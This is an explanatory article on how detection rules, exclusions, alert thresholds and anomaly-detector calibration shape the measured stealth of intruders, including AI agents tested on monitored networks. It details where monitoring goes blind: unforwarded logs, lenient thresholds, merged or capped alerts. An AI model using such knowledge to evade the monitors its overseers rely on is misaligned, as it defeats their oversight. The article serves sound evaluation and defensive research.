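# How detection rule tuning and alert thresholds change the measured stealth of an intruder

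## What a stealth score is and how detector settings enter it

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of attack. Software on each machine logs events such as logins, program starts and file changes, other software searches the logs for suspicious patterns, and people investigate the matches. An intruder's stealth is how well the intruder avoids being noticed. Companies that hire testers to break into their networks want to know how stealthy the testers were, because an intrusion that nobody noticed points to a gap in the defences. Researchers who test AI agents against monitored networks want to know how stealthy the agents were.

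A stealth score measures how well an intruder avoids detection, usually by counting the alerts the detectors raised or timing how long the first one took. An alert is a detector's report that an event or group of events may be an attack. The score therefore depends on both what the intruder did and how someone had set the detectors. That person was probably thinking about how many alerts a small team can read in a day, not about measuring intruders.

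### From event to analyst

Suppose an intruder on a Windows machine uses certutil, a built-in utility, to encode a file as text before sending it out. Defenders won't learn of this unless a record of it reaches the system they use to search for intrusions. In many organisations that system is a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers and analyses logs from across the network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage accounts on a Windows network, leaving a blind spot for the other two. An intruder who worked only on those two would leave no trace in the platform, and would look perfectly stealthy whatever detection rules the platform ran.

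If the record does arrive, detection rules run over it. A detection rule is a standing query that raises an alert when a log record matches. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of how the rules in one large public collection change over the years, gives a rule for this case, which matches when the program is certutil and the command line contains the encode option. Someone has to have chosen to run that rule, and may also have added an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer alerts. One example in the study involves a rule about the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Windows Defender upgrades delete and re-create such tasks, and each upgrade was raising an alert, so a maintainer exempted the kind of account the upgrades run under. After that change, some recorded events no longer raised an alert, even though they were the same as events that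 had raised one before.

Anomaly detectors work without a fixed pattern. They build a profile of normal activity over a training period of days or weeks, score new activity by how far it departs from that profile, and alert when the score reaches a threshold. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of a maximum number of failed connection attempts in 60 seconds. An intruder who makes 20 failed attempts a minute sets off an alert if the maximum is 10 but not if it is 50. The choice of training period also matters, because malicious activity during training can end up in the profile as normal.

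Severity thresholds also affect the score. In Wazuh, a widely used open-source monitoring platform, the matching rule gives each event a level. By default, according to Wazuh's *Alert management*, the software stores alerts of level 3 and above and emails only those of level 12 and above. Each cut-off is a single number in a configuration file. With these defaults, a deleted file, which the documentation shows at level 7, would appear in the alert log but would not trigger an email. An evaluator who counts log entries would therefore record one alert for it, while one who counts emails would record none.

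The platform may then group alerts, merge duplicates or limit how many it passes on. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran distinguish this handling from exclusions because it happens after a rule has matched and doesn't change the rule's text. It can affect a stealth score as much as exclusions do. NIST notes that some products suppress alerts when an attacker generates many of them in a short time, to avoid overwhelming the system. The alert count then stops rising while the intruder is at their noisiest.

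The remaining alerts go into a queue at the security operations centre, the team that reads alerts and responds to them. The team has an alert budget, meaning the number of false alarms its analysts have time to examine each day. When more arrive than they can examine, someone raises a threshold or adds an exclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep tuning their platforms as the network and the threats change, so two tests of the same network a year apart probably ran under different settings.

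### The scores, and what they are functions of

Four stealth scores are common. Call the recorded events that one intrusion left in the logs its trace.

- No alert at all. The intruder passes if no event in the trace led to an alert and fails otherwise.
- Alert count, where a lower number means more stealth.
- Share of actions unreported: the fraction of events in the trace that led to no alert.
- Time to first alert, from the intruder's first action. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, who ran AI attackers against AI defenders, use a version of this in which a log entry or a response by the defender also stops the clock.

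These measures can give conflicting results for the same intrusion. An intruder who sets off one alert in the first minute and then works undisturbed for a week scores badly on time to first alert but very well on the share unreported. Time to first alert is undefined for an intruder who never sets off an alert, so averaging it over several runs requires a convention for the missing values.

Let x be the trace, s all the settings along the path, and S(x, s) the score. If S changes very little when only s changes, published stealth scores describe intruders, and readers can compare them across studies. If S changes a lot, a difference between scores from two differently configured networks may be due entirely to the settings.

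Answering this properly requires a recording, because in a live exercise a change in s can also change x. A defender who receives an alert may block the intruder, who then tries something else. With a recording, one can replay the same events under different settings. The replay is exact for some detectors. For example, most of the rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran study, which use a common format called Sigma, check one record at a time and keep nothing from earlier ones, so the rule's text and the record's content determine whether there is an alert. Replay is more complicated for anomaly detectors, because their score for an event depends on a profile learned from everything else on the network, and that profile has to count as part of s.

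Product testing already separates x from s to some extent. MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security products against imitations of known attackers. According to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the analyst firm Forrester, the detection rounds come first, and vendors then get a day for configuration changes and retests. The changes can include more detection rules and data collection. A vendor's result after that day is for the product at a different s.

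Stealth can be scored without a detector. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) gives the complete record of an AI agent's actions to three language models. Each returns a verdict (failure or no failure) and a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect tradecraft. The agent's score is the mean of the three numbers, and the run counts as a failure if at least two of the three judges call it one. This method has no detector thresholds or exclusions, but its own settings still affect the result. At least as many runs would fail if a single vote were enough, and the instructions to the judges determine what counts as noisy. Dawson and Wood grant that reasonable experts may disagree over whether a given scanning pattern is noisy. The score is best read as a measure of how carefully the agent behaved. An agent could score well and still trip a strict detector, or score badly and go unnoticed on a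 network where nobody was collecting the relevant logs.

### Two kinds of error and the curve that joins them

A true positive is an alert on an attack, and a false positive is an alert on anything else. A false negative is an attack that raises no alert, and a true negative is ordinary activity that raises no alert. Some false positives are benign triggers, where the rule matched what its writer intended but the activity was legitimate, as when an administrator encodes a file with certutil for an ordinary reason.

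Three rates summarise these outcomes. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary events on which it alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks. Recall is calculated only from attacks and the false-positive rate only from ordinary events, but precision also depends on how common attacks are.

Recall and the false-positive rate tend to move together. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also includes Rudolph the reindeer. A detector that alerts on every event has a recall and a false-positive rate of 1, and one that never alerts has 0 for both. Each setting of a detector gives one pair of rates, called its operating point. The line through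 all the operating points is the detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. A good detector's curve climbs steeply from the lower left corner and then flattens out. It should have no dips, because choosing at random between the settings on either side of a dip would do better than using the setting at the bottom of it.

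People move a detector along the curve when they make it stricter, so that it alerts more readily, or less strict. Improving the detector itself, for instance by giving it better data, raises the whole curve. Both changes affect stealth scores, and you can't tell from a score alone which one happened. If a tester sets off fewer alerts this year than last, the tester may have become more careful, the detector may have become worse, or someone may have made an otherwise unchanged detector less strict to reduce the number of alerts.

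### Why the base rate pushes settings towards silence

Most of the ROC curve is useless in practice because attacks are so rare among logged events. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick people. Ignoring how common the condition is, its base rate, is called the base-rate fallacy.

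For a detector, with I for an intrusion event and A for an alert, Bayes' theorem gives the precision:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Here P(A | I) is recall and P(A | ¬I) is the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagines a small installation with about two dozen users that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. That makes 20 malicious records in a million, so P(I) is 0.00002. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a perfect recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.00001 give a precision of only 66%. Lowering recall to 0.7 reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 0.001 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

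Take the same network and compare two settings of one detector, a strict one and a lenient one.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False-positive rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| True alerts a day | 18 | 10 |
| False alerts a day | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 50% |
| Malicious events unreported | 10% | 50% |

Under the strict setting, about 18 of 1,018 alerts are true, and under the lenient one, about 10 of 20. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, which is a plausible assumption, the strict setting takes about 170 hours of work a day and the lenient one a little over three. A small team will choose the lenient setting, and a large team may well do the same because of alert fatigue. The share of the intruder's events that go unreported then rises from 10% to 50%, even though the intruder's behavior hasn't changed.

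Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He defines it as the false-positive rate, but he also writes of a "50% false alarm rate" when he means that half of all alarms are false. Under the lenient setting, the first rate is 0.001% and the second is 50%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, takes the term to mean the false-positive rate and argues that the field still has no clear idea how low it must be. The unit also matters. To calculate daily counts, Axelsson groups records by tens into 100,000 "events" a day, so a rate of 0.00001 gives one false alarm a day. Counted per record, as in the table, the same rate gives ten.

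The base rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and his figure of 20 malicious events in a million is not a measurement of networks in general. The direction of the effect is much more certain. Suppose a test network has few ordinary users and logs only 10,000 benign events a day, along with the same 20 malicious ones. The strict setting now produces 10 false alarms instead of 1,000, and its precision is about 64%. An evaluator can use that setting in the laboratory, although no small team could handle its false alarms on a busy network, so the same intruder will look less stealthy in the laboratory than in the field.

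How much a score changes also depends on which score it is. Take one of the two intrusions, with ten recorded events at six-minute intervals, and suppose the detector finds nine of them under the strict setting and five under the lenient one. The share unreported rises from 10% to 50%. The alert count falls from nine to five, but if the platform groups alerts by machine and all ten events happened on the same machine, the count is one under both settings. The no-alert score doesn't change, because the intruder triggers alerts under either setting. The time to first alert under the lenient setting depends on which five events it misses. If it misses the last five, the first alert comes as soon as the intruder acts, and if it misses the first five, the alert comes half an hour later.

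## Scoring one recorded intrusion at several settings

Re-scoring a recorded intrusion means replaying the same trace at another setting and counting again, so any difference between the two counts comes from the setting.

Public recordings make this fairly easy to try. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) provides the alerts that three intrusion detectors raised during eight variations of the same attack on a simulated company network. The attacker scans the network, uploads a page that runs commands on a web server, cracks passwords and finally gains administrator rights. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed one of the eight recordings through Wazuh and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 concerned the attack. Two rules about web requests that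 the server rejected with an error produced 220 of these. Without those two rules, the intruder's total in the sample drops to 5. Only two of the 225 alerts concerned the step that gave the attacker administrator rights, and the rest came from scanning, so the original count mostly measured how noisily the attacker scanned.

Thresholds can matter as much as rules. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) study detectors that give an anomaly score to each process, file and network socket on a machine. One detector alerts on any score above the highest score in an attack-free sample. When they shrank that sample, the threshold fell and the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores on the test data stayed the same.

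### Changes that can only add alerts

Let E(s) be the set of recorded events that raise an alert at setting s. Suppose a stricter setting s′ keeps every alert that s raised, and perhaps adds some:

$$E(s) \subseteq E(s')$$

Lowering a threshold on fixed scores, adding a rule or deleting an exclusion cannot reduce the alert count, increase the share of the intruder's events that goes unreported, or delay the first alert, because every event that raised an alert before still does. Evaluators can use this to check their own work. If someone lowers a threshold and the intruder's alert count goes down, something else must have changed too.

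A new setting can raise more alerts overall while losing some that the old setting raised. A rewritten rule might match ten new events but miss one that the old version matched. If the missed event was the intruder's first, the first alert comes later even though the new rule matches more events. Retraining an anomaly detector can change every score, raising some and lowering others.

How the platform handles alerts after a match can also break the property. Suppose it merges alerts less than ten minutes apart. Alerts at 12:00 and 12:16 count as two, but if a stricter setting adds one at 12:08, all three merge and the count falls to one. A cap on the queue can have a similar effect because extra false alarms may displace alerts on the intruder, as happened in one replay by Moon and colleagues.

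### Two intruders who change places

Two intruders can switch order even when each one's score moves in only one direction. In an invented example, two intruders each perform five actions, and a detector scores every action from 0 to 1.

- Intruder A's actions score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.92, in that order. A is careful four times and then does something blatant.
- Intruder B's actions score 0.65, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. B is moderately suspicious all the way through.

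| Threshold | Alerts (A) | Alerts (B) | Unreported (A) | Unreported (B) | First alert (A) | First alert (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% | action 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 0% | action 5 | action 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 40% | 0% | action 3 | action 1 |

On all three measures, B is stealthier at 0.9 and A is stealthier at 0.5 and 0.3. Two evaluators with the same detector and recordings could therefore publish opposite rankings without either miscounting. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't change the ranking, but A's lead shrinks from four alerts to two.

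The intruders' ranking doesn't switch at the same threshold on every measure. At a threshold of 0.64, each intruder draws one alert, so they tie on alert count and on share unreported. But B's alert comes on the first action and A's on the fifth, so A is already ahead on time to first alert.

An exact test of whether changing the threshold can reverse the order of two intruders' alert counts is to sort each intruder's scores from highest to lowest and compare them in pairs. If one intruder's score is at least as high in every pair, that intruder draws at least as many alerts at every threshold. Here A has the higher score in the top pair (0.92 against 0.65) and B has the higher score in the other four, so which intruder draws more alerts depends on the threshold. A plot of alert count against threshold would show two lines that cross, and a result reported at one threshold shows the order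 on only one side of the crossing.

I'd expect crossings to be common among real intruders, but the available evidence is about detectors.

According to *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018), two ROC curves cross more often in practice than one lies entirely above the other. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran eleven families of detection pipeline on the same simulated events. At their own settings, simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks and a tuned pipeline that combines weak signals found 63%. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the signature rules found almost nothing, while the tuned pipeline still found 63%.

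### Whether there was any alert at all

The no-alert score behaves differently from the other three. An intruder fails it if any action reaches the threshold, so only the highest score in the trace matters. A's highest score is 0.92 and B's is 0.65. Both pass at thresholds above 0.92, only A fails at thresholds above 0.65 and up to 0.92, and both fail at 0.65 or below. Changing the threshold can therefore make two single traces tie on this measure but cannot reverse their order.

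This holds only when a single threshold changes. Suppose a network has one detector for logins, where A stands out, and another for file access, where B stands out. A strict login detector and a lenient file detector catch only A, and reversing the settings catches only B.

Changing a detector's single threshold can also reverse the order when each intruder makes several runs and the evaluator reports the share of runs with an alert. Suppose intruder C's highest score is 0.95 in two runs out of ten and 0.40 in the other eight, while intruder D's is 0.70 every time. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector catches C in 20% of runs and D in none, so D measures as stealthier. At 0.6, it still catches C in 20% of runs but catches D in all of them, which makes C the stealthier of the two.

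A score that needs only one hit also discards a lot of information. Time-series anomaly detection has a similar measure, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any moment in it. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which recall is perfect whether the detector flags one moment or two, and whether it flags them early or late. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), random guessing can beat state-of-the-art methods on this kind of measure, because a long enough stretch will probably contain a lucky guess.

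### Alerts that come by chance

Intrusions have the same problem with luck. False alarms keep arriving from unrelated activity while the intruder works, and an evaluator who counts every alert during the session will count those too. If false alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a day (a Poisson process), the probability of at least one in a session of h hours is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda h/24}$$

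At 10 false alarms a day, a six-hour session would contain 2.5 on average. An intruder who did nothing would fail the no-alert test in about 92% of sessions, because at least one false alarm would occur. In a long session, the first false alarm would come after 2.4 hours on average, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a time to detection.

Session length also distorts comparisons. At the same rate, a one-hour session has about a 34% chance of a false alarm, and a 24-hour session is almost certain to have one. An intruder who works slowly to avoid notice therefore gets a worse score just for taking longer. If a stricter setting produces 100 false alarms a day, even a one-hour session has a 98% chance of one, so the no-alert score hardly differs between intruders.

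The Poisson assumption has precedents, including *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which fits a Poisson distribution to the alerts that harmless traffic raised in each time period. But real alerts tend to come in bursts. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analyses 251 million alerts from a university network. Critical alerts averaged 5.64 a minute with a standard deviation of 14.26, whereas a Poisson process with that average would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. These alerts include responses to real attacks as well as false alarms, but they are still a good reason to distrust the 92%. If the ten daily false alarms came in bursts of five, a six-hour session would still average 2.5 of them, but the chance of getting any would be only about 39%.

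Running the network without an intruder measures the background directly. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, using a network of 37 virtual machines where software translated alerts into attack steps every 30 seconds. They treated every reported attack step as false. For each attack step, the probability of a false report in each interval averaged 1.7%, or 3.3% when simulated employees were using the machines. At 3.3%, a two-hour session would produce about eight false reports of each attack step.

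Control runs show how many alerts to expect by chance, but to identify which ones those are, an evaluator has to match alerts to the intruder's events. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in slides for *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, compare two ways to do this. Matching by time assigns every alert during an attack step to that step, which causes errors when alerts arrive late, steps overlap or a false alarm falls in the window. Matching by event looks up the log line behind each alert, or the addresses, port and time for network traffic, and checks whether the attacker caused it. This method is only as accurate as the log's labels, and it leaves some alerts unlabelled.

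In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues matched by event, a rule about encrypted connections raised 3 alerts on the attack and 273 on ordinary activity. Attributing all 276 to the intruder would be wrong for 99% of them.

Event matching still requires a choice about how close a match has to be. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alarms from a detector called ThreaTrace, whose own label list marks 12,852 items in the recording as part of the attack. Only seven of the alarms were on listed items, so a strict match leaves 99.95% of the attack items unreported. ThreaTrace's scoring also credits the same alarms with listed items up to two links away, which raises the number found to 12,847 and leaves 0.04% unreported. The list is also disputable, since another list for the same recording has only 46 attack items.

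### What a replay cannot recover

Replaying a trace assumes that the intruder would have done the same things under the new setting. *CausalSim* (2022), which covers simulations of computer systems in general, calls this the exogenous trace assumption, meaning that the change being tested does not affect what the trace records. Changes to detection settings often break this assumption because people and software respond to alerts.

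Nyberg and colleagues ran an automated attacker against several defenders that could shut down or isolate machines. They calculated an attack cost that grew with the importance of the machines the attacker controlled and the time it held them. Against an attacker that explored widely, with simulated employees present, the average cost was 10,875 when the defender did nothing, 2,050 with a simple defender that acted on every reported attack step, and 1,806 with human operators, though only two people took part in that condition. A trace from the undefended network would contain many actions that a working defence would have prevented.

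A replay gives some scores more reliably than others. Suppose nobody responded during the recording, and defenders would have acted only on alerts about the intruder. A stricter setting would then have changed nothing before the first such alert, so the replay correctly shows whether there was one and the time to first alert. The alert count is less reliable. At a threshold of 0.3, intruder A triggers three alerts in the replay and B triggers five. If a defender had isolated the machine at the first alert, each would have triggered only one, A after three actions and B after one.

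A recording made while defenders were responding may stop where they blocked the intruder. Replaying it at a more lenient setting removes the alert that led to the block, but doesn't show what the intruder would have done next. Scores that include the defender's judgement are even harder to recalculate. The AI defender in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues continuously reviewed alerts, login records and network traffic, so an evaluator who changed the alerts would also have to run the defender again.

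False alarms can also affect the intruder by adding to the defender's workload. When Nyberg and colleagues added simulated employees to the network, the average attack cost for the simple defender facing a more focused attacker rose from 931 to 1,479. They suggest that the attacker may have gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts. A stricter setting could therefore conceivably help the intruder in a live exercise, so the monotonic property applies only to a fixed trace.

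Missing records are a simpler problem, but replay cannot restore them. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a scripted nine-step attack on a small simulated company network. The detectors raised alerts on four steps with the default Windows logging and on six with fuller logging. The two additional steps were the theft of stored credentials and the change that made a backdoor start automatically. The Sigma rules, which rely heavily on the extra records, produced no alerts from the default logs. Replaying those logs with the same rules would again give alerts on only four steps, so the researchers had to rerun the attack with fuller logging.

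An evaluator with full logs can also delete some records and recount, to see what a network with poorer logging would have reported. It therefore helps to record as much as possible and keep the raw events, because someone who saved only the alerts can recount at a more lenient setting but not at a stricter one. Gaps in the logs are easy to overlook. In the experiments by Nyberg and colleagues, a technical mistake left the attacker's starting machine without monitoring software, and nobody noticed during the whole evaluation. An early version of their isolation command also stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts, so the attacker's activity there was no longer reported.

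Even complete logs must be replayed with the right timing, because some Wazuh rules alert only when a pattern occurs a certain number of times within an interval. If an evaluator loaded several days of logs in a few minutes, widely spaced events could look like a rapid series. Wazuh does not support analysing old log files, so Landauer and colleagues wrote a script that read the timestamps in the logs and fed the logs into Wazuh in real time.

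### When to run the intrusion again

A fresh run is necessary when the new setting would have changed what the intruder did or what the network recorded. This includes automatic blocking, a different response by the defenders, new log sources, and an intruder who checks which detectors are present and adapts to them. Measuring how much an intruder varies between attempts also requires fresh runs, because one trace records only one attempt. For a new threshold, rule or exclusion that triggers no response, replay takes less work and gives a cleaner comparison.

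Rerunning an attack at each setting, instead of replaying one recording, reintroduces variation between runs. Uetz and colleagues ran their scripted attack ten times under each logging configuration on each of two laptops, for 40 runs in all. The number of detected steps never varied within a configuration, but the number of alerts did. Opening the malicious attachment led to an average of 5.7 alerts on one laptop and 5.9 on the other. They suspect that small performance differences caused the network detector to miss some packets. If single runs at different settings differ by one or two alerts, the settings may therefore not be the cause.

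Simulations can remove some of this noise. Canale draws any additions to the simulated world from a separate stream of random numbers, so switching on a feature adds new events without changing the existing ones. On real or virtual machines, evaluators have to repeat runs and check that the attack works. For several rounds, Nyberg and colleagues credited their defenders with stopping an attacker that was malfunctioning. They found the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing, and from then on they began each day with an undefended run. A stealth test needs the same check, because an attack that fails to start raises no alerts and can be mistaken for a stealthy one.

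## How thresholds on anomaly scores are chosen and how stable they are

Many research detectors for single machines score processes and files by how unusual their recorded history is. They start from a provenance graph, a timed record of what each process did to files and network connections. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a web server that receives a request, opens a page file, reads it and sends the contents back. The server process, the file and the remote address are nodes in the graph, and each interaction between two nodes is an edge.

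The detector's model trains on activity from a period without attacks. For example, *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes Velox, a small detector that converts the file paths, command lines and addresses at the two ends of an edge into numbers. It uses these numbers to predict which kind of system call connected the two nodes, and the size of the prediction error is the edge's anomaly score. After a few days of training, a web server reading a page file is easy to predict, but the same server starting a command shell probably isn't if it never did so in training. Each node gets the highest score of any of its edges, so one unusual interaction can make a process look suspicious no matter how much ordinary work it also does.

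Anomaly scores have no fixed scale. A score of 5 may be high for one model and ordinary for another, so someone has to choose a threshold for each model.

### The highest benign score as the threshold

A common rule sets the threshold at the highest score in validation data, which is benign activity that the model did not train on. The rule requires no knowledge of attacks, but its false alarm rate depends on the amount of validation data.

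Suppose there are N validation items, all benign, and one more benign item from the test period. Assume that no two scores are equal and that the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Each item then has the same chance of having the highest score. The test item raises a false alarm only if it is the highest, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

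With N benign items in the validation period and M in the test period, the expected number of false alarms is M/(N + 1). Under these assumptions, this number doesn't depend on the quality of the model, which affects only how many attack items score above the threshold. If the two periods contain the same number of benign items, the expected number of false alarms is about one, whether the network is large or small.

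The experiment in which Moon and colleagues shrank the validation set fits this formula well. They used a recording called CADETS, from an exercise that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran to test such detectors. The validation day contained 111,331 items and the test period about 281,500 benign ones, so the formula predicts 2.5 false alarms. The detector raised 2. They then reset the threshold 100 times, each time using 500 validation items drawn at random. For these smaller samples, the formula predicts an average of 562 false alarms. The measured median was 464, with the middle half of the draws between 203 and 869. A few draws miss all the high-scoring items, which raises the average above the median. The same assumptions predict a median of about 390, with the middle half between 162 and 780.

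Because the spread is wide, anyone who calibrates only once has about a one in twenty chance of getting a false-alarm rate at least three times the average, even if every assumption holds.

The amount of validation data also changes how stealthy an intruder looks. Suppose an intruder's most unusual item scores higher than all but one in 10,000 benign items. The detector reports it only if none of the N validation items scored higher, which has probability (1 − 0.0001)^N if the validation scores are independent.

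| Validation items | Expected false alarms among 281,500 benign items | Chance that the detector reports the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 562 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 37% |
| 111,331 | 2.5 | 0.0015% |

Collecting more benign data therefore makes the detector more lenient and the intruder look stealthier. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the false-alarm rate first. If the threshold is the k-th highest of N validation scores, the same argument gives a false-alarm rate of k/(N + 1), so the evaluator can raise k as N grows to hold that rate steady. With 111,331 validation items, setting the threshold at the 111th highest score gives about one false alarm per 1,000 benign items.

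### When the benign days differ

Exchangeability is a strong assumption because it requires validation and test activity to be alike. On another DARPA recording, CLEARSCOPE, the validation data for one model contained only 70 network connections. The model raised 10,340 false alarms in the test period, and 8,496 of them were for network connections that had not occurred in training. Seventy examples were evidently too few to show how high a harmless new connection could score. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), a paper on a shared software framework for these detectors, gives software updates and administrative maintenance as examples of legitimate activity that often scores high because it is rare. If no update occurs during the validation week, the threshold can be too low for a week that has one.

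The length of the observation period also matters because an item keeps its highest score, so a process watched for five days has more chances of a high score than one watched for a day. If daily scores were independent and identically distributed, the chance that a process's five-day maximum exceeded all N one-day validation scores would be 5/(N + 5), which is nearly five times the chance for a single day when N is large. Real processes tend to repeat their behavior, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a threshold from a short validation period may still be too low for a long test.

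Retraining can also change the alerts, even when the data stay the same. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of Velox for CADETS with identical settings except for a random seed used in converting text to numbers. Each copy had its own threshold, set at its highest validation score. Four copies raised more than 1,000 alerts each, while the other 36 averaged fewer than four. An evaluator who trained only one copy could have got either result and could not have known how typical it was.

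*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented eight detectors and found nine shortcomings that made them impractical to deploy. Bilot and Pasquier list unstable results among the nine, along with thresholds that are fixed, arbitrary and set by hand. For example, the released code for Kairos, one of the detectors, contains a separate threshold for each day, and Moon and colleagues could find no record of how these thresholds were chosen.

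### Choosing a detector with the test labels

Moon and colleagues read the code of nine released detectors and ran four of them. In their main comparisons, they kept the alerts or the trained models fixed and changed one step of the evaluation, so they could attribute changes in the result to that step.

Four of the nine detectors used the test data's attack labels to choose a setting or a model. Orthrus (the detector by Jiang and colleagues) and Velox saved copies of the model during training and kept the one that did best on the test attacks. ThreaTrace's code retrained and pruned its models until recall on the test attacks exceeded 0.8 and precision exceeded 0.7. MAGIC's code used the labelled test results to set the threshold, with a target recall of 0.9976 for CADETS, although the MAGIC paper describes a threshold based on benign false positives.

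A stealth score computed at MAGIC's threshold would be circular, because the code lowers the threshold until the detector has found nearly all the labelled items. The share left unreported is therefore about 0.2%, whatever the intruder did. A more careful intruder would cause a lower threshold and more false alarms, but the score would not change.

Some methods use the test data, but not its labels, to decide what to report. Bilot and Pasquier describe Orthrus as splitting the nodes above its threshold into two groups by score and reporting the higher group. Moon and colleagues found that the released code splits the 20 highest test scores into two groups instead of using the validation threshold. One group always has higher scores, so this detector would report something even on a day without an attack. Bilot and colleagues count such clustering as data snooping because it assumes that an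 attack is present.

### Attack detection precision

To measure the effect of choosing checkpoints with test labels, Moon and colleagues used attack detection precision (ADP), the main measure in the work by Bilot and his co-authors. It summarises how many separate attacks a detector can find and how precise its alerts are while it does so. An attack counts as found if the detector flags at least one of its items. Let C(p) be the largest share of attacks that the detector finds at any threshold where its precision is p. Then

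$$\text{ADP} = \int_0^1 C(p)\,dp$$

In practice, the calculation joins the measured points with straight lines and stops at the highest precision the detector reaches.

An invented recording contains two attacks and thousands of benign items. The highest-scoring item belongs to the first attack, the next two are benign, and the fourth belongs to the second attack. Alerting on only the top item gives a precision of 1 but finds half the attacks, while alerting on the top four finds both at a precision of 0.5. The ADP is about 0.88. If the second attack's item ranked 200th instead of fourth, the ADP would be about 0.51.

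ADP covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't show what happens at the one a defender uses. It also doesn't measure how many of the intruder's actions the detector found or how long the first alert took. One Orthrus model had an ADP of 0.501, but the last attack to appear in its ranked list first showed up in 6,754th place. An analyst working down the list would have had to examine thousands of items to find that attack, and by that standard the intruder was very stealthy.

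Moon and colleagues trained 40 models for each combination of detector and recording, and saved seven checkpoints of each model. They compared choosing the last checkpoint with choosing the one that had the highest ADP on the test attacks. The Velox figures come from a version in which they had corrected a programming error.

| Detector and recording | Mean ADP, checkpoint chosen on test attacks | Mean ADP, last checkpoint |
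|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The better detector on each recording stayed the same, but the scores fell by roughly half. Most of the difference was luck, since the averages came within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint when the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by how well the other 39 models had done at that stage of training. These four cases are also more extreme than most. Across 30 configurations, the last checkpoint did worse in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032.

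Reporting the best of several training runs adds to the problem. The headline figures in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* are best-case scores, according to its *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The appendix supplies saved Velox models for reproducing these scores and warns that training from scratch gives significantly different results. When Moon and colleagues trained the corrected Velox five times for a later THEIA recording, its ADP ranged from 0.01 to 1.00.

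Ordinary precision can also be misleading, depending on what counts as a correct alarm. ThreaTrace reported a precision of 0.938 on CADETS, although only 7 of its 994 alarms were listed attack items. Its scoring credited listed items near an alarm and dropped false alarms near a listed item, which changed 7 out of 994 into 12,847 out of 13,690. Nearby items may still help an investigation, but an analyst who opened all 994 alarms would have found a listed item in only 0.7% of them.

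### Thresholds from validation data alone

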